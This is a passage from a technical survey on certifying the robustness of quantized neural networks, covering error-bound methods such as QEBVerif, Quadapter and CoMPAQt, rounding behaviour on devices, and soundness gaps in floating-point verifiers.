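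The next layer widens the gap. With 864 inputs and weights of the same size, a bound that ignores cancellation grows by a factor of 43, from 0.9 to 39, which exceeds any plausible margin. The real error is probably closer to 0.1, which a margin of 0.3 would cover. So whether the rule succeeds depends more on how well one can bound δ than on how much quantization really changes the output.

Small weights limit the error from quantization. If the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1, no layer amplifies the errors it receives. Rounding the activations of five layers then contributes at most 5/32 to δ, which requires a margin of about 0.31. Interval training favours such weights, but they also keep the scores close together. With inputs between 0 and 1 and no biases, no score can exceed 1, so a margin of 0.31 is hard to achieve.

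### Computing a bound on the error

*Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (Li, Drummond and Duncan, 2020) bounds the output error with a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices that solvers can handle reliably. The method replaces each nonlinear operation with constraints that the operation always satisfies. For y = ReLU(s), for example, these are y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y(y − s) = 0. The solver then searches for the smallest error bound that follows from adding multiples of these constraints for both the floating-point and the quantized network.

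The bound limits the L2 norm of the error over all outputs. If that norm is at most D, the margin between two classes changes by at most √2 · D (about 1.41D), so the certificate needs a margin above √2 · D instead of 2D.

The experiments used random networks with one input, one output and ten neurons per hidden layer, with parameters rounded to multiples of 0.25. The table shows the typical ratio of the bound to the actual error, calculated from the reported results.

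| Hidden layers | Bound divided by actual error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.9 s |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.4 s |
| 3 | 10 | 20 s |
| 4 | 20 | 88 s |

The bound gets looser with depth, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, so a computation that takes 88 seconds for 40 neurons would take about 700 years for 1,000. Li and colleagues also leave out saturation and activation rounding, and activation rounding was the larger worst-case term in the calculation above.

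*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) includes both. It tracks the two networks together, because bounding each one separately and subtracting gives loose bounds. For the earlier neuron with weights 3 and −2, the exact output lies in [9.5, 14.5] and the rounded output lies in [9, 14]. Subtracting the first interval from the second gives a difference between −5.5 and 4.5. The actual difference is either −0.5 or 0, because the exact output is a multiple of one half and is rounded down.

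QEBVerif instead passes the difference itself from layer to layer. Suppose quantization changes a weight w by a, and the neuron's input x already differs by d between the networks. Then the product differs by

(w + a)(x + d) − wx = ax + (w + a)d

Because a is a known constant, the analysis avoids the product of two unknowns that appears in a proof covering every possible rounding. Rounding the neuron's output adds at most half a step, and clipping adds more cases. A floating-point ReLU neuron can be always on, always off, or either depending on the input, and a clipped integer neuron has six such patterns, so the analysis handles 18 combinations. One version propagates plain intervals. A slower and usually more accurate version propagates linear expressions, which lets some errors cancel.

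If this analysis can't prove the desired error bound, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. With enough time, a solver then either proves the bound or finds an input that violates it. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons and 4 to 10 bits, on MNIST and on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance task. In a small 4-bit example, the largest error is 0.067, compared with 0.044 if only the weights are quantized, so a bound that covers only weight quantization would be invalid for the full integer network.

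For classifiers, however, QEBVerif checks only the score of the predicted class, while the 2δ rule needs a bound for every class. If quantization lowers the correct class's score from 2.9 to 2.85 and raises an unchecked class's score from 2.6 to 2.9, the prediction becomes wrong. Repeating the check for each class would provide the missing bounds but take ten times as much computation for MNIST. *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to run such checks in parallel.

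### Choosing the bit widths to fit the proof

One can also start from a property and find how many bits each layer needs to preserve it. *Certified quantization strategy synthesis for neural networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Quadapter, a tool that does this. For each layer, Quadapter computes a set of values from which the rest of the network is guaranteed to produce an acceptable output. It then picks the smallest bit width that keeps all possible outputs of the quantized layer inside this set.

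Suppose the correct class wins whenever a hidden neuron's value is at least 2.1, and that value stays between 2.4 and 4 within the radius. Rounding to the nearest whole number can turn 2.4 into 2, which is too low. Rounding to the nearest half changes the value by at most 0.25, so it stays above 2.1 and one fractional bit is enough. Unlike the 2δ rule, this approach doesn't penalize errors that move the neuron in a harmless direction.

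Computing the full set of safe values is too hard, so Quadapter uses mixed-integer programming to find part of it. The certificate remains valid, but the tool may select more bits than necessary. In reported tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 512 neurons, it preserved robustness with only a minor loss of accuracy. It also preserved the absence of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave.

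### A confidence threshold for every possible input

The methods so far cover a region around one image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen wanted a guarantee for inputs not known in advance. Their system, CoMPAQt, runs the quantized network first and checks whether the top class's score leads the others by enough to prove that the floating-point network would pick the same class.

For each class c, CoMPAQt computes a threshold d_c, the largest lead with which the quantized network can choose c while the floating-point network chooses another class, over all inputs with values between 0 and 1. If the quantized network chooses c with a larger lead, the floating-point network is guaranteed to choose c too. In the 4-bit example from the first section, the quantized network wrongly chooses the first class for the input (0.7, 0) with a lead of about 0.057, so the threshold for that class must be at least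 that large.

The 2δ rule gives an upper limit for this threshold, d_c. If δ bounds the error for every possible input and the floating-point network scores some class i above c, then c's score can exceed i's by at most 2δ in the quantized network. CoMPAQt computes d_c directly because its true value may be much lower than 2δ.

CoMPAQt does this with a mixed-integer program that contains both networks. An exact model of a quantized ReLU neuron with b bits needs b + 2 binary variables, with b for the rounding steps and two for clipping. An eight-bit neuron therefore needs ten, compared with one for an ordinary ReLU. CoMPAQt drops the b step variables and lets the output lie anywhere within half a step of the unrounded value. It also drops one of the clipping variables if the neuron can't reach its upper limit. If the neuron can reach it, CoMPAQt sometimes replaces that variable with a looser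 approximation, as long as the added error is below 0.1. These simplifications allow outputs that the real network can't produce, so they can raise the threshold but never make it too low.

The program also links each quantized neuron to its floating-point counterpart by limiting how far apart the two can be. These links helped the most. On an 8-bit network for credit data, the average threshold was 3.38 without links or shortcuts, 1.36 with links alone and 1.14 with both. If the solver reaches its 1.5-hour limit, it returns the best upper bound so far, which is still a valid threshold.

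The next table shows results for two networks, each with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, after post-training quantization.

| Dataset and bits | Average threshold | Test inputs with guaranteed agreement | Test inputs that actually agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, 8 | 0.93 | 80.75% | 99.82% |
| Credit, 12 | 0.08 | 99.04% | 99.99% |
| Credit, 16 | 0.005 | 99.9% | 100% |
| MNIST, 8 | 1.85 | 13.95% | 98.66% |
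| MNIST, 12 | 0.16 | 90.98% | 99.91% |
| MNIST, 16 | 0.012 | 99.42% | 99.99% |

At eight bits, CoMPAQt can guarantee agreement between the floating-point and quantized networks for only about one MNIST image in seven, although they agree on nearly all of them. The guaranteed share is low because the threshold has to cover the worst case over all possible inputs, most of which look nothing like a digit. On a convolutional network for the credit data, quantization-aware training raised the guaranteed share at eight bits from 75.3% to 95.53%.

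### Falling back to higher precision

When the lead is too small, CoMPAQt runs a network with more bits. Suppose the thresholds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network picks that class with a lead of 2. The system skips the 12-bit network, where a lead of 2 would probably still be too small, and runs the 16-bit one. If no quantized network has a large enough lead, it runs the floating-point network. The final answer therefore always matches the floating-point network's answer, which is the basis for the claim of 100% consistency.

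On average, this reduced the floating-point network's computation by a factor of 3.8. Ordinary quantization reduced it by a further factor of 1.4 but guaranteed nothing. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen count computation rather than measuring time or energy use. They count each multiplication as the square of its number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as 64 and a 32-bit floating-point one as 576, because 24 of its bits enter the multiplication. On the MNIST network above, starting at 8 bits came to 213 per multiplication, more than the 178 for starting at 12 bits, because the 8-bit attempt failed so often.

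The device must also be able to run the floating-point network, and even the quantized networks keep their sums and biases in floating point, which rules out integer-only chips. For devices that can't hold high-precision networks, CoMPAQt offers an ensemble of up to four low-precision networks from separate training runs. It returns the first output that passes the threshold of the network that produced it. At eight bits on the credit data, the share of inputs with a guarantee rose from 94.83% with one network to 99.97% with four. But that guarantee refers to the floating-point version of the network that produced the output, which may disagree with the original.

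Small disagreements can matter when decisions build on each other. The team simulated 10,000 encounters between two aircraft, with a steering decision every second for 300 seconds. The 8-bit networks led the aircraft an average of 72,104 feet away from the floating-point networks' path, and the 16-bit networks an average of 4,669 feet. With CoMPAQt, the paths were identical. A different path isn't necessarily dangerous, and in the encounter that the paper illustrates, the 8-bit networks kept the aircraft a safe distance apart.

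All these networks are tiny. The aircraft networks have two hidden layers of 25 neurons, and the largest image classifier has two convolutional layers. Computing a threshold for every possible input is much harder than computing a bound around one image, so it may remain infeasible for larger networks for some time.

### Agreement is not robustness

A quantized network that always outputs the same class as a fragile floating-point network is equally fragile. If a small change to an image makes the original network misclassify it, CoMPAQt will return the same wrong class.

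But agreement works very well with a certificate. If a verifier has proved the floating-point network robust around an image, the CoMPAQt system with its fallback is robust there too, whatever the margin. The 2δ rule, by contrast, loses every image whose margin is too thin. However, the certificate covers the whole system, not the 8-bit network on its own.

An attacker could still slow the system by looking for inputs with small leads. In the worst case, an input passes through all four networks, and the computation per multiplication is 1,040, or 1.8 times that of the floating-point network alone.

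### A simple check for equilibrium networks

For one unusual architecture, a short formula replaces the solver. An equilibrium network feeds a layer's output back into the same layer until the values stop changing. With ReLU, the final state z satisfies

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b)

In a monotone equilibrium network, the weights W guarantee that exactly one such state exists. The guarantee requires m, the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W, to be positive.

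Rounding the weights adds an error matrix ΔW. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, show that m falls by at most ‖ΔW‖₂, the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector. The guarantee therefore survives if

‖ΔW‖₂ < m

They also bound how far the state moves, relative to its original length:

‖z̃ − z‖₂ / ‖z‖₂ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (m − ‖ΔW‖₂)

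where z̃ is the state after rounding. With a single neuron, z = 0.5z + 1 has the solution 2, and m is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Rounding the weight to 0.75 moves the solution to 4. The formula allows a change of 0.25/(0.5 − 0.25), or 100%, which is exactly what happens. Rounding the weight to 1 gives z = z + 1, which has no solution.

A network with 100 units trained on MNIST had 98.22% accuracy and m = 0.227. At three and four bits, ‖ΔW‖₂ was well above m and the computation did not settle. At five bits, ‖ΔW‖₂ was 1.25 times m but the computation still settled, which is possible because ‖ΔW‖₂ < m is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. At eight bits, ‖ΔW‖₂ was 0.035, so the state could move by at most 18%, and accuracy was 98.24%. With quantization-aware training, the network also worked at four bits, with 96.78% accuracy.

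The check uses the actual rounding errors rather than the worst case. For weights between −1 and 1, the worst 8-bit rounding error of a 100-by-100 matrix could have a norm of 0.39, which would fail the check.

None of this proves anything about the predicted class. To apply the 2δ rule, one would have to bound how far the state moves for every input within the radius, then multiply that bound by the output layer's weights. Rounding the state at each iteration also adds errors, which Li and colleagues show can build up by a factor of 1/(1 − r), where r is the rate at which the computation converges. For the MNIST network, r is at best about 0.992, which gives a factor of about 130.

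### Does ordinary 8-bit rounding destroy certified accuracy?

At a 2022 workshop, Vaishnavi and colleagues presented their work as the first study of how model compression interacts with certified robustness. It does not answer this question because their work is on distillation rather than rounding, and a distilled network's scores are not guaranteed to stay within a small δ of the large network's.

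Evidence on the effect of rounding itself is limited. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found small 8-bit losses in 2020, but for a network without certified training. Xu and Singh report both a doubtful collapse and a loss of about two points for networks trained with SABR.

The calculations above also suggest that quantization reduces robustness only slightly, at least when the format's range is wide enough to avoid saturation. Typical rounding errors are far below their worst-case bounds, so only images with small margins should be at risk. Certified accuracy could still fall much further than robustness. If the computed δ is twenty times the real error, as it was for the four-layer networks in the semidefinite test, an image needs twenty times the margin that the real error requires to keep its certificate.

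## Does the certificate hold for the code that runs on the chip?

A certificate from random smoothing covers the code that runs on the chip if the developer collects the votes on the chip itself. Interval bounds and solvers work from a mathematical description of the network, so their guarantees hold on the chip only if the compiled code computes exactly what the description specifies.

### Three versions of one network

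Training produces the simulated integer network, a floating-point program that rounds at each step. An export tool turns it into an integer model, a file containing the integer weights and biases, scales and zero-points. A compiler or library then supplies the kernels, the routines that multiply, add and round on a particular chip.

Jacob and colleagues designed the training program and the integer arithmetic together. They claim "a high degree of correspondence" between the two, but not equality. In the *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, Google explains to chip makers how to support the 8-bit models of LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite). Google accepts that some chips will deviate slightly and give results that are not bit-exact. It offers tests with a tolerance for each operation, but no hard guarantees.

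The existing certificates cover different versions of the network, and none covers the compiled kernels that run on the chip. QA-IBP computes its bounds on the simulated integer network. The solver-based verifiers encode integer arithmetic, so their proofs apply to an exported model that uses the same arithmetic. The CACTUS certificates of Xu and Singh and the proofs from Zhang and colleagues' bit-flip verifier most likely cover networks with rounded weights and real-valued activations.

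### From the training program to the exported model

The MNIST network that Lechner and colleagues trained with QA-IBP would fit LiteRT's format almost exactly. The table assumes that one of each weight's eight bits holds the sign.

| | QA-IBP network | LiteRT | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0 to 255, steps of 1/32 | −128 to 127 with a zero-point | subtract 128, set the zero-point to −128 |
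| Weights | −128 to 127, steps of 1/64 | −127 to 127, zero-point 0 | none, but −128 is not allowed |
| Biases | 8 bits, steps of 1/8 | 32 bits, steps of 1/2048 | multiply by 256 |
| Rounding | down | no rule in the specification | depends on the kernel |

LiteRT requires the bias step to equal the activation step times the weight step, which is 1/2048 here. It also forbids the weight −128, which represents −2 here and is far larger in magnitude than a typical weight. If that weight did occur, the exporter would have to change it to −127, and the developer would have to certify the changed network.

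Other formats fit less well. According to NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types*, TensorRT, the company's software for running networks on its GPUs, centres the ranges of both weights and activations on zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they can use only the 128 values from 0 to 127 of a signed 8-bit integer. A network certified with 256 activation levels would need coarser steps or a smaller range to run on TensorRT, and either change would make it a different network from the one certified.

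Batch normalization is another place where the versions can differ. During training it is a separate operation, but the exporter folds it into the weights. Jacob and colleagues use the formula

w_fold = γw / √(v + e)

where γ is a trained scale, v is a running average of the variance of the layer's outputs, and e is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight is 32 steps of 1/64, or 0.5, and folding multiplies it by 1.3. The result, 0.65, is 41.6 steps, so the exporter rounds it to 42. A proof that used the weights before folding would not cover this network. Jacob and colleagues therefore fold first and round afterwards, even in the training program. This matters for the reproduction of QA-IBP by Xu and Singh, which uses batch normalization.

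The exporter may also add a final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores in exact arithmetic, but LiteRT stores the probabilities in steps of 1/256. Suppose the correct class leads nine equal rivals by 1/32, which is one activation step in the MNIST network. Its probability is 0.1028 and each rival's is 0.0997. Both round to 26/256, so a rule that breaks ties by lowest index may choose the wrong class. The device should compare the scores before softmax, or the proof should include the rounding of the probabilities.

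The input needs similar care, because a certificate starts from the integers that enter the first layer, and the device may resize and rescale the image before that. If it scales pixels to run from 0 to 1 and rounds them to steps of 1/32, pixel value 3 becomes 0 and pixel value 4 becomes 1/32. A change of one pixel step can therefore move the input by about eight pixel steps. The bounds remain valid if the verifier applies the same rescaling and rounding to both ends of each pixel's interval.

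### Which way does the device round?

QA-IBP rounds down, while Jacob and colleagues round to the nearest integer. Devices that round to the nearest integer can still differ in how they round exact halves.

| Rule | −1.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nearest, halves away from zero | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Nearest, halves up | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Nearest, halves to even | −2 | 2 | 3 |

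Jacob and colleagues want to round halves away from zero, but the rounding shift instruction on ARM processors, which most phones use, rounds them up. They report that this small upward bias can considerably reduce a network's accuracy, so their kernel corrects the result after the shift. NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes* specifies a third rule, rounding halves to the even neighbour, for a 4-bit floating-point format.

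Exact halves are common in the QA-IBP network, occurring in about one sum in 64, because it divides each sum by 64. Rounding to the nearest integer instead of rounding down affects many more sums, since it changes the result whenever the remainder is 32 or more, which is about half the time. On a device that rounds to the nearest integer, about half the positive activations would be one step higher than in the certified network, unless they had already reached the maximum.

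A kernel may also round twice. Jacob and colleagues write the requantization factor M as

M = M₀ · 2⁻ⁿ, with M₀ between 0.5 and 1

The device multiplies by M₀ and rounds, then shifts by n bits and rounds again. For M = 1/64, M₀ is 0.5 and n is 5. A sum of 31 should give 31/64, or about 0.48, which rounds to 0. But the multiplication gives 15.5, which the device rounds to 16. The shift then gives 16/32, or 0.5, which the device rounds to 1.

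All these rules, including the double rounding, preserve order, so the interval proof works for any of them if the verifier uses the same rule as the kernel.

A developer can also adapt the network to a device that rounds to the nearest integer. Subtracting 32 from a sum before dividing by 64 makes this rounding give the same result as rounding down. For example, a sum of 63 becomes (63 − 32)/64, or about 0.48, which rounds to 0, while a sum of 64 becomes exactly one half, which rounds up to 1. If the device rounds twice, the number to subtract is 33, so the developer has to know whether it rounds once or twice. The exporter can include the subtraction in the 32-bit bias. How the device rounds negative halves doesn't matter in the hidden layers, because ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. With this correction, a QA-IBP network trained for rounding down could run otherwise unchanged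 on a kernel that rounds to the nearest integer.

For most networks M is not a power of two, and the device stores M₀ as a 32-bit integer with at least 30 bits of relative accuracy. The training program uses a floating-point value instead. The difference is so small that it can change the rounded result only when a scaled sum is extremely close to a rounding boundary. A proof can avoid this difference by using the stored integer.

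### Can a floating-point program add the integers correctly?

The simulated integer network adds up its products in floating point, while the device uses a 32-bit integer. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore leaves it unchanged.

In the MNIST network, each neuron in the last convolutional layer reads a 3-by-3 patch from 384 channels, which makes 3 × 3 × 384 = 3,456 inputs. An activation is at most 255 and a weight at most 128 in absolute value, so a product is at most 32,640. The largest possible sum is

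3,456 × 32,640 = 112,803,840

This is nearly seven times the floating-point limit but only about 5% of what a signed 32-bit integer can hold, so the device's sum is exact, while the simulated sum might not be. The two sums could differ in any layer with more than 514 inputs, including every convolutional layer except the first.

An error in the running total can change a neuron's output when the total passes 2²⁴ and negative products later bring it below 16,320. At or above 16,320, the output stays at its maximum of 255, so an error of a few units in a final sum of 20 million has no effect. But if the total loses a single unit on the way back down, a final sum of 64 can become 63, which rounds down to an output of 0 instead of 1. The QA-IBP loss does not require the correct class to lead by more than one step, so even this error could invalidate a certificate.

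A check on each neuron's weights can rule this out. No running total can exceed 255 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, plus the bias. Ignoring the small bias, the total stays below 2²⁴ if that sum is at most 65,793 weight steps. With 3,456 weights, the average absolute weight can be up to 19 steps, or about 0.30. For the bounds, the limit is half that, about 0.15, because the centres of the intervals can be half-integers.

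If the average weight is 0.05 in absolute value, as in the earlier calculation for the CIFAR-10 network, both conditions hold easily, and the floating-point sums are exact regardless of the order of addition. So the simulated and integer sums probably agree in the published MNIST network, and anyone with the weights could confirm it in seconds. The check is valid only if the program adds the products directly. Some fast convolution routines transform the data first, which introduces fractions that floating point can't represent exactly.

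The argument also relies on QA-IBP's scales being powers of two, which floating point represents exactly. With an arbitrary scale such as 0.1, products and sums usually need rounding even when they are small.

### When partial sums overflow

A 32-bit integer can hold the sums, but a kernel may first add a few products in a narrower integer because this is faster. Jacob and colleagues avoid the weight −128 so that these partial sums don't overflow. If activations lie between −128 and 127 and weights between −127 and 127, the sum of two products is at most 32,512 in absolute value, which fits in a signed 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. If weights could also be −128, the sum could reach 32,768, one more than the maximum.

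Suppose a different kernel uses activations from 0 to 255 and lets its 16-bit totals saturate. A neuron has weights 127, 127 and −127, and all three inputs are 255. The exact sum is 32,385. But the first two products add up to 64,770, which saturates at 32,767, and adding the third product, −32,385, leaves 382. At radius 0, QA-IBP's centre-and-radius formula gives the interval [32,385, 32,385], which doesn't contain the device's result.

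Intervals can still work, because saturating addition preserves order. The lowest result occurs when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. If each input in the example can be 254 or 255, the kernel's steps give 382 in this case and 509 in the opposite case, so the neuron's result always lies in [382, 509]. The verifier has to add the products in the same order as the kernel, because subtracting the third product from the second before adding the first would give 32,385 again.

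Wrap-around behaves differently. If the 16-bit total wraps, 64,770 becomes −766, and subtracting 32,385 gives −33,151, which wraps to 32,385, the exact sum. Intermediate overflow does no harm as long as the final sum fits, and the order of addition doesn't matter. But if the final sum doesn't fit, neither method gives valid bounds, so the proof has to rule out such an overflow.

### What goes wrong with floating-point verifiers

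The result of a floating-point sum also depends on the order of addition, which a GPU may change from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

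Szász and colleagues showed that interval bounds are valid for a program that always adds numbers in the same order, provided the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounds its bounds outwards. If the order is unknown or changes, the bounds can fail. They also showed that adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest possible result, so a verifier can't use that order as the worst case. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

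To show the practical effect, they modified an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of addition. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly on a GPU when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% one at a time. They then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. Each verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the modified networks, including the one that reacted to precision.

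These networks were deliberately built as attacks, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one like them. Without an attacker, floating-point differences are usually tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal. The results are more worrying for someone who gets a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a verifier to check it. According to Szász and colleagues, the earlier attack by Jia and Rinard works only if the verifier and the deployed program use different precision.

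One of the tools that failed was β-CROWN, a close relative of the verifier that Xu and Singh used for their certificates. The same problem affects any integer network that keeps some layers in floating point. Lechner and colleagues note that QA-IBP can handle such mixtures, but the bounds for the floating-point layers would have to follow the device's order of addition. Hwang and colleagues avoid this problem in their existence theorem by defining every sum as left to right, so the theorem applies to programs that add in that order.

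Quantization complicates the proof for a network, but when the network uses only integers, it is easier to show that the proof applies to the program. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a partial sum saturates, so the result doesn't depend on the number of processor cores or images per batch. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative that allows practically sound verification.

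### Computing the bounds in integers

The verifier can avoid floating point altogether. QA-IBP's centres and radii can be half-integers, but doubling them removes the halves. If input x_j lies between l_j and u_j, then

2μ = sum over j of w_j (l_j + u_j) + 2b

2r = sum over j of |w_j| (u_j − l_j)

and the bounds for the sum are (2μ − 2r)/2 and (2μ + 2r)/2. In the earlier example, the neuron has weights 3 and −2 and bias 4, and its inputs lie between 9 and 11 and between 4 and 6. Then 2μ is 3 × 20 − 2 × 10 + 8 = 48, and 2r is 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10. The bounds are 38/2 = 19 and 58/2 = 29, as before.

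This takes two integer matrix products per layer, as many as the floating-point version needs. l_j + u_j can reach 510, which requires nine bits, so the verifier can't use 8-bit multiplication for the first product. The doubled sums fit easily into 32 bits, even for 3,456 inputs.

Training can stay in floating point, because a mistake there can only produce a worse network, which the final check would reveal. In *NITI*, Wang, Rasoulinezhad and colleagues (2020) showed that ordinary networks can also be trained entirely in integer arithmetic, using the 8-bit operations of modern GPUs, but they did not train on interval bounds.

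### Checking the compiled code

Because the results are integers, the developer can test whether the kernel's output matches the model's exactly. The developer should compare the activations of every layer, not just the predicted class, because a difference of one step rarely changes the class of an ordinary test image.

Some parts of the computation are small enough to test completely. An 8-bit multiplication has 65,536 possible inputs. Requantization depends only on the sum, which can take about 225 million values in the layer with 3,456 inputs. A program can try all of them quickly, which would reveal any disagreement caused by rounding halves differently or rounding twice. The summation has far too many possible inputs for such a test, so checking it requires reasoning about the kernel, such as proving that no partial sum can overflow.

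Google's tolerance tests don't guarantee exact agreement, since a chip can pass them and still be wrong by a step. The proof could include this tolerance by widening every interval by one step at each end, but if the average weight is 0.05, a one-step change in all 3,456 inputs can shift the next neuron by 173 steps out of 255. A network that interval bounds can certify must have smaller weights in most places, but a class that leads by only one step still leaves no room for tolerance. Exact agreement is therefore much more useful than close agreement for interval certificates.

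Checked compilation would replace the tests with a proof. One approach is to prove once that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program. Another is to have a separate tool prove, after each compilation, that the compiled code and the integer model compute the same function. Yang, Tan and colleagues have a machine-code proof for one-bit networks, but it covers their proof checker, not the network on the device.

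The developer also has to renew the certificate when the software changes. A new version of the exporter may round or fold differently, and a new library may replace a kernel. If the exported integers stay the same, the developer only needs to repeat the kernel checks. If any weight, scale or zero-point changes, the network needs new bounds, but computing them takes only about two passes per image. Recording the rounding rule, the partial-sum width, the compiler version and a checksum of the model file would show which parts of the certificate are out of date.

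A checksum of the weights in memory is also useful, because an ordinary certificate holds only if the weights don't change. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that flip stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory.

### Certified networks on real devices

Lechner and colleagues do not report running their networks on an integer-only chip. Jacob and colleagues ran integer networks on Qualcomm phone processors, where 8-bit arithmetic made face detection nearly twice as fast and lowered precision by about two percentage points, but they did not certify robustness. Lin and colleagues came closer with IntRS, which computes approximate certificates from the votes of integer code. They ran that code on a desktop processor.

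The simplest test for an interval-trained network would be to export the published MNIST weights to an 8-bit format, correct the biases for the device's rounding, and compare every activation on the 10,000 test images with the integer model's. The network has a few million weights and needs only 8-bit multiplication and 32-bit addition, so ordinary phone hardware should be able to run it.
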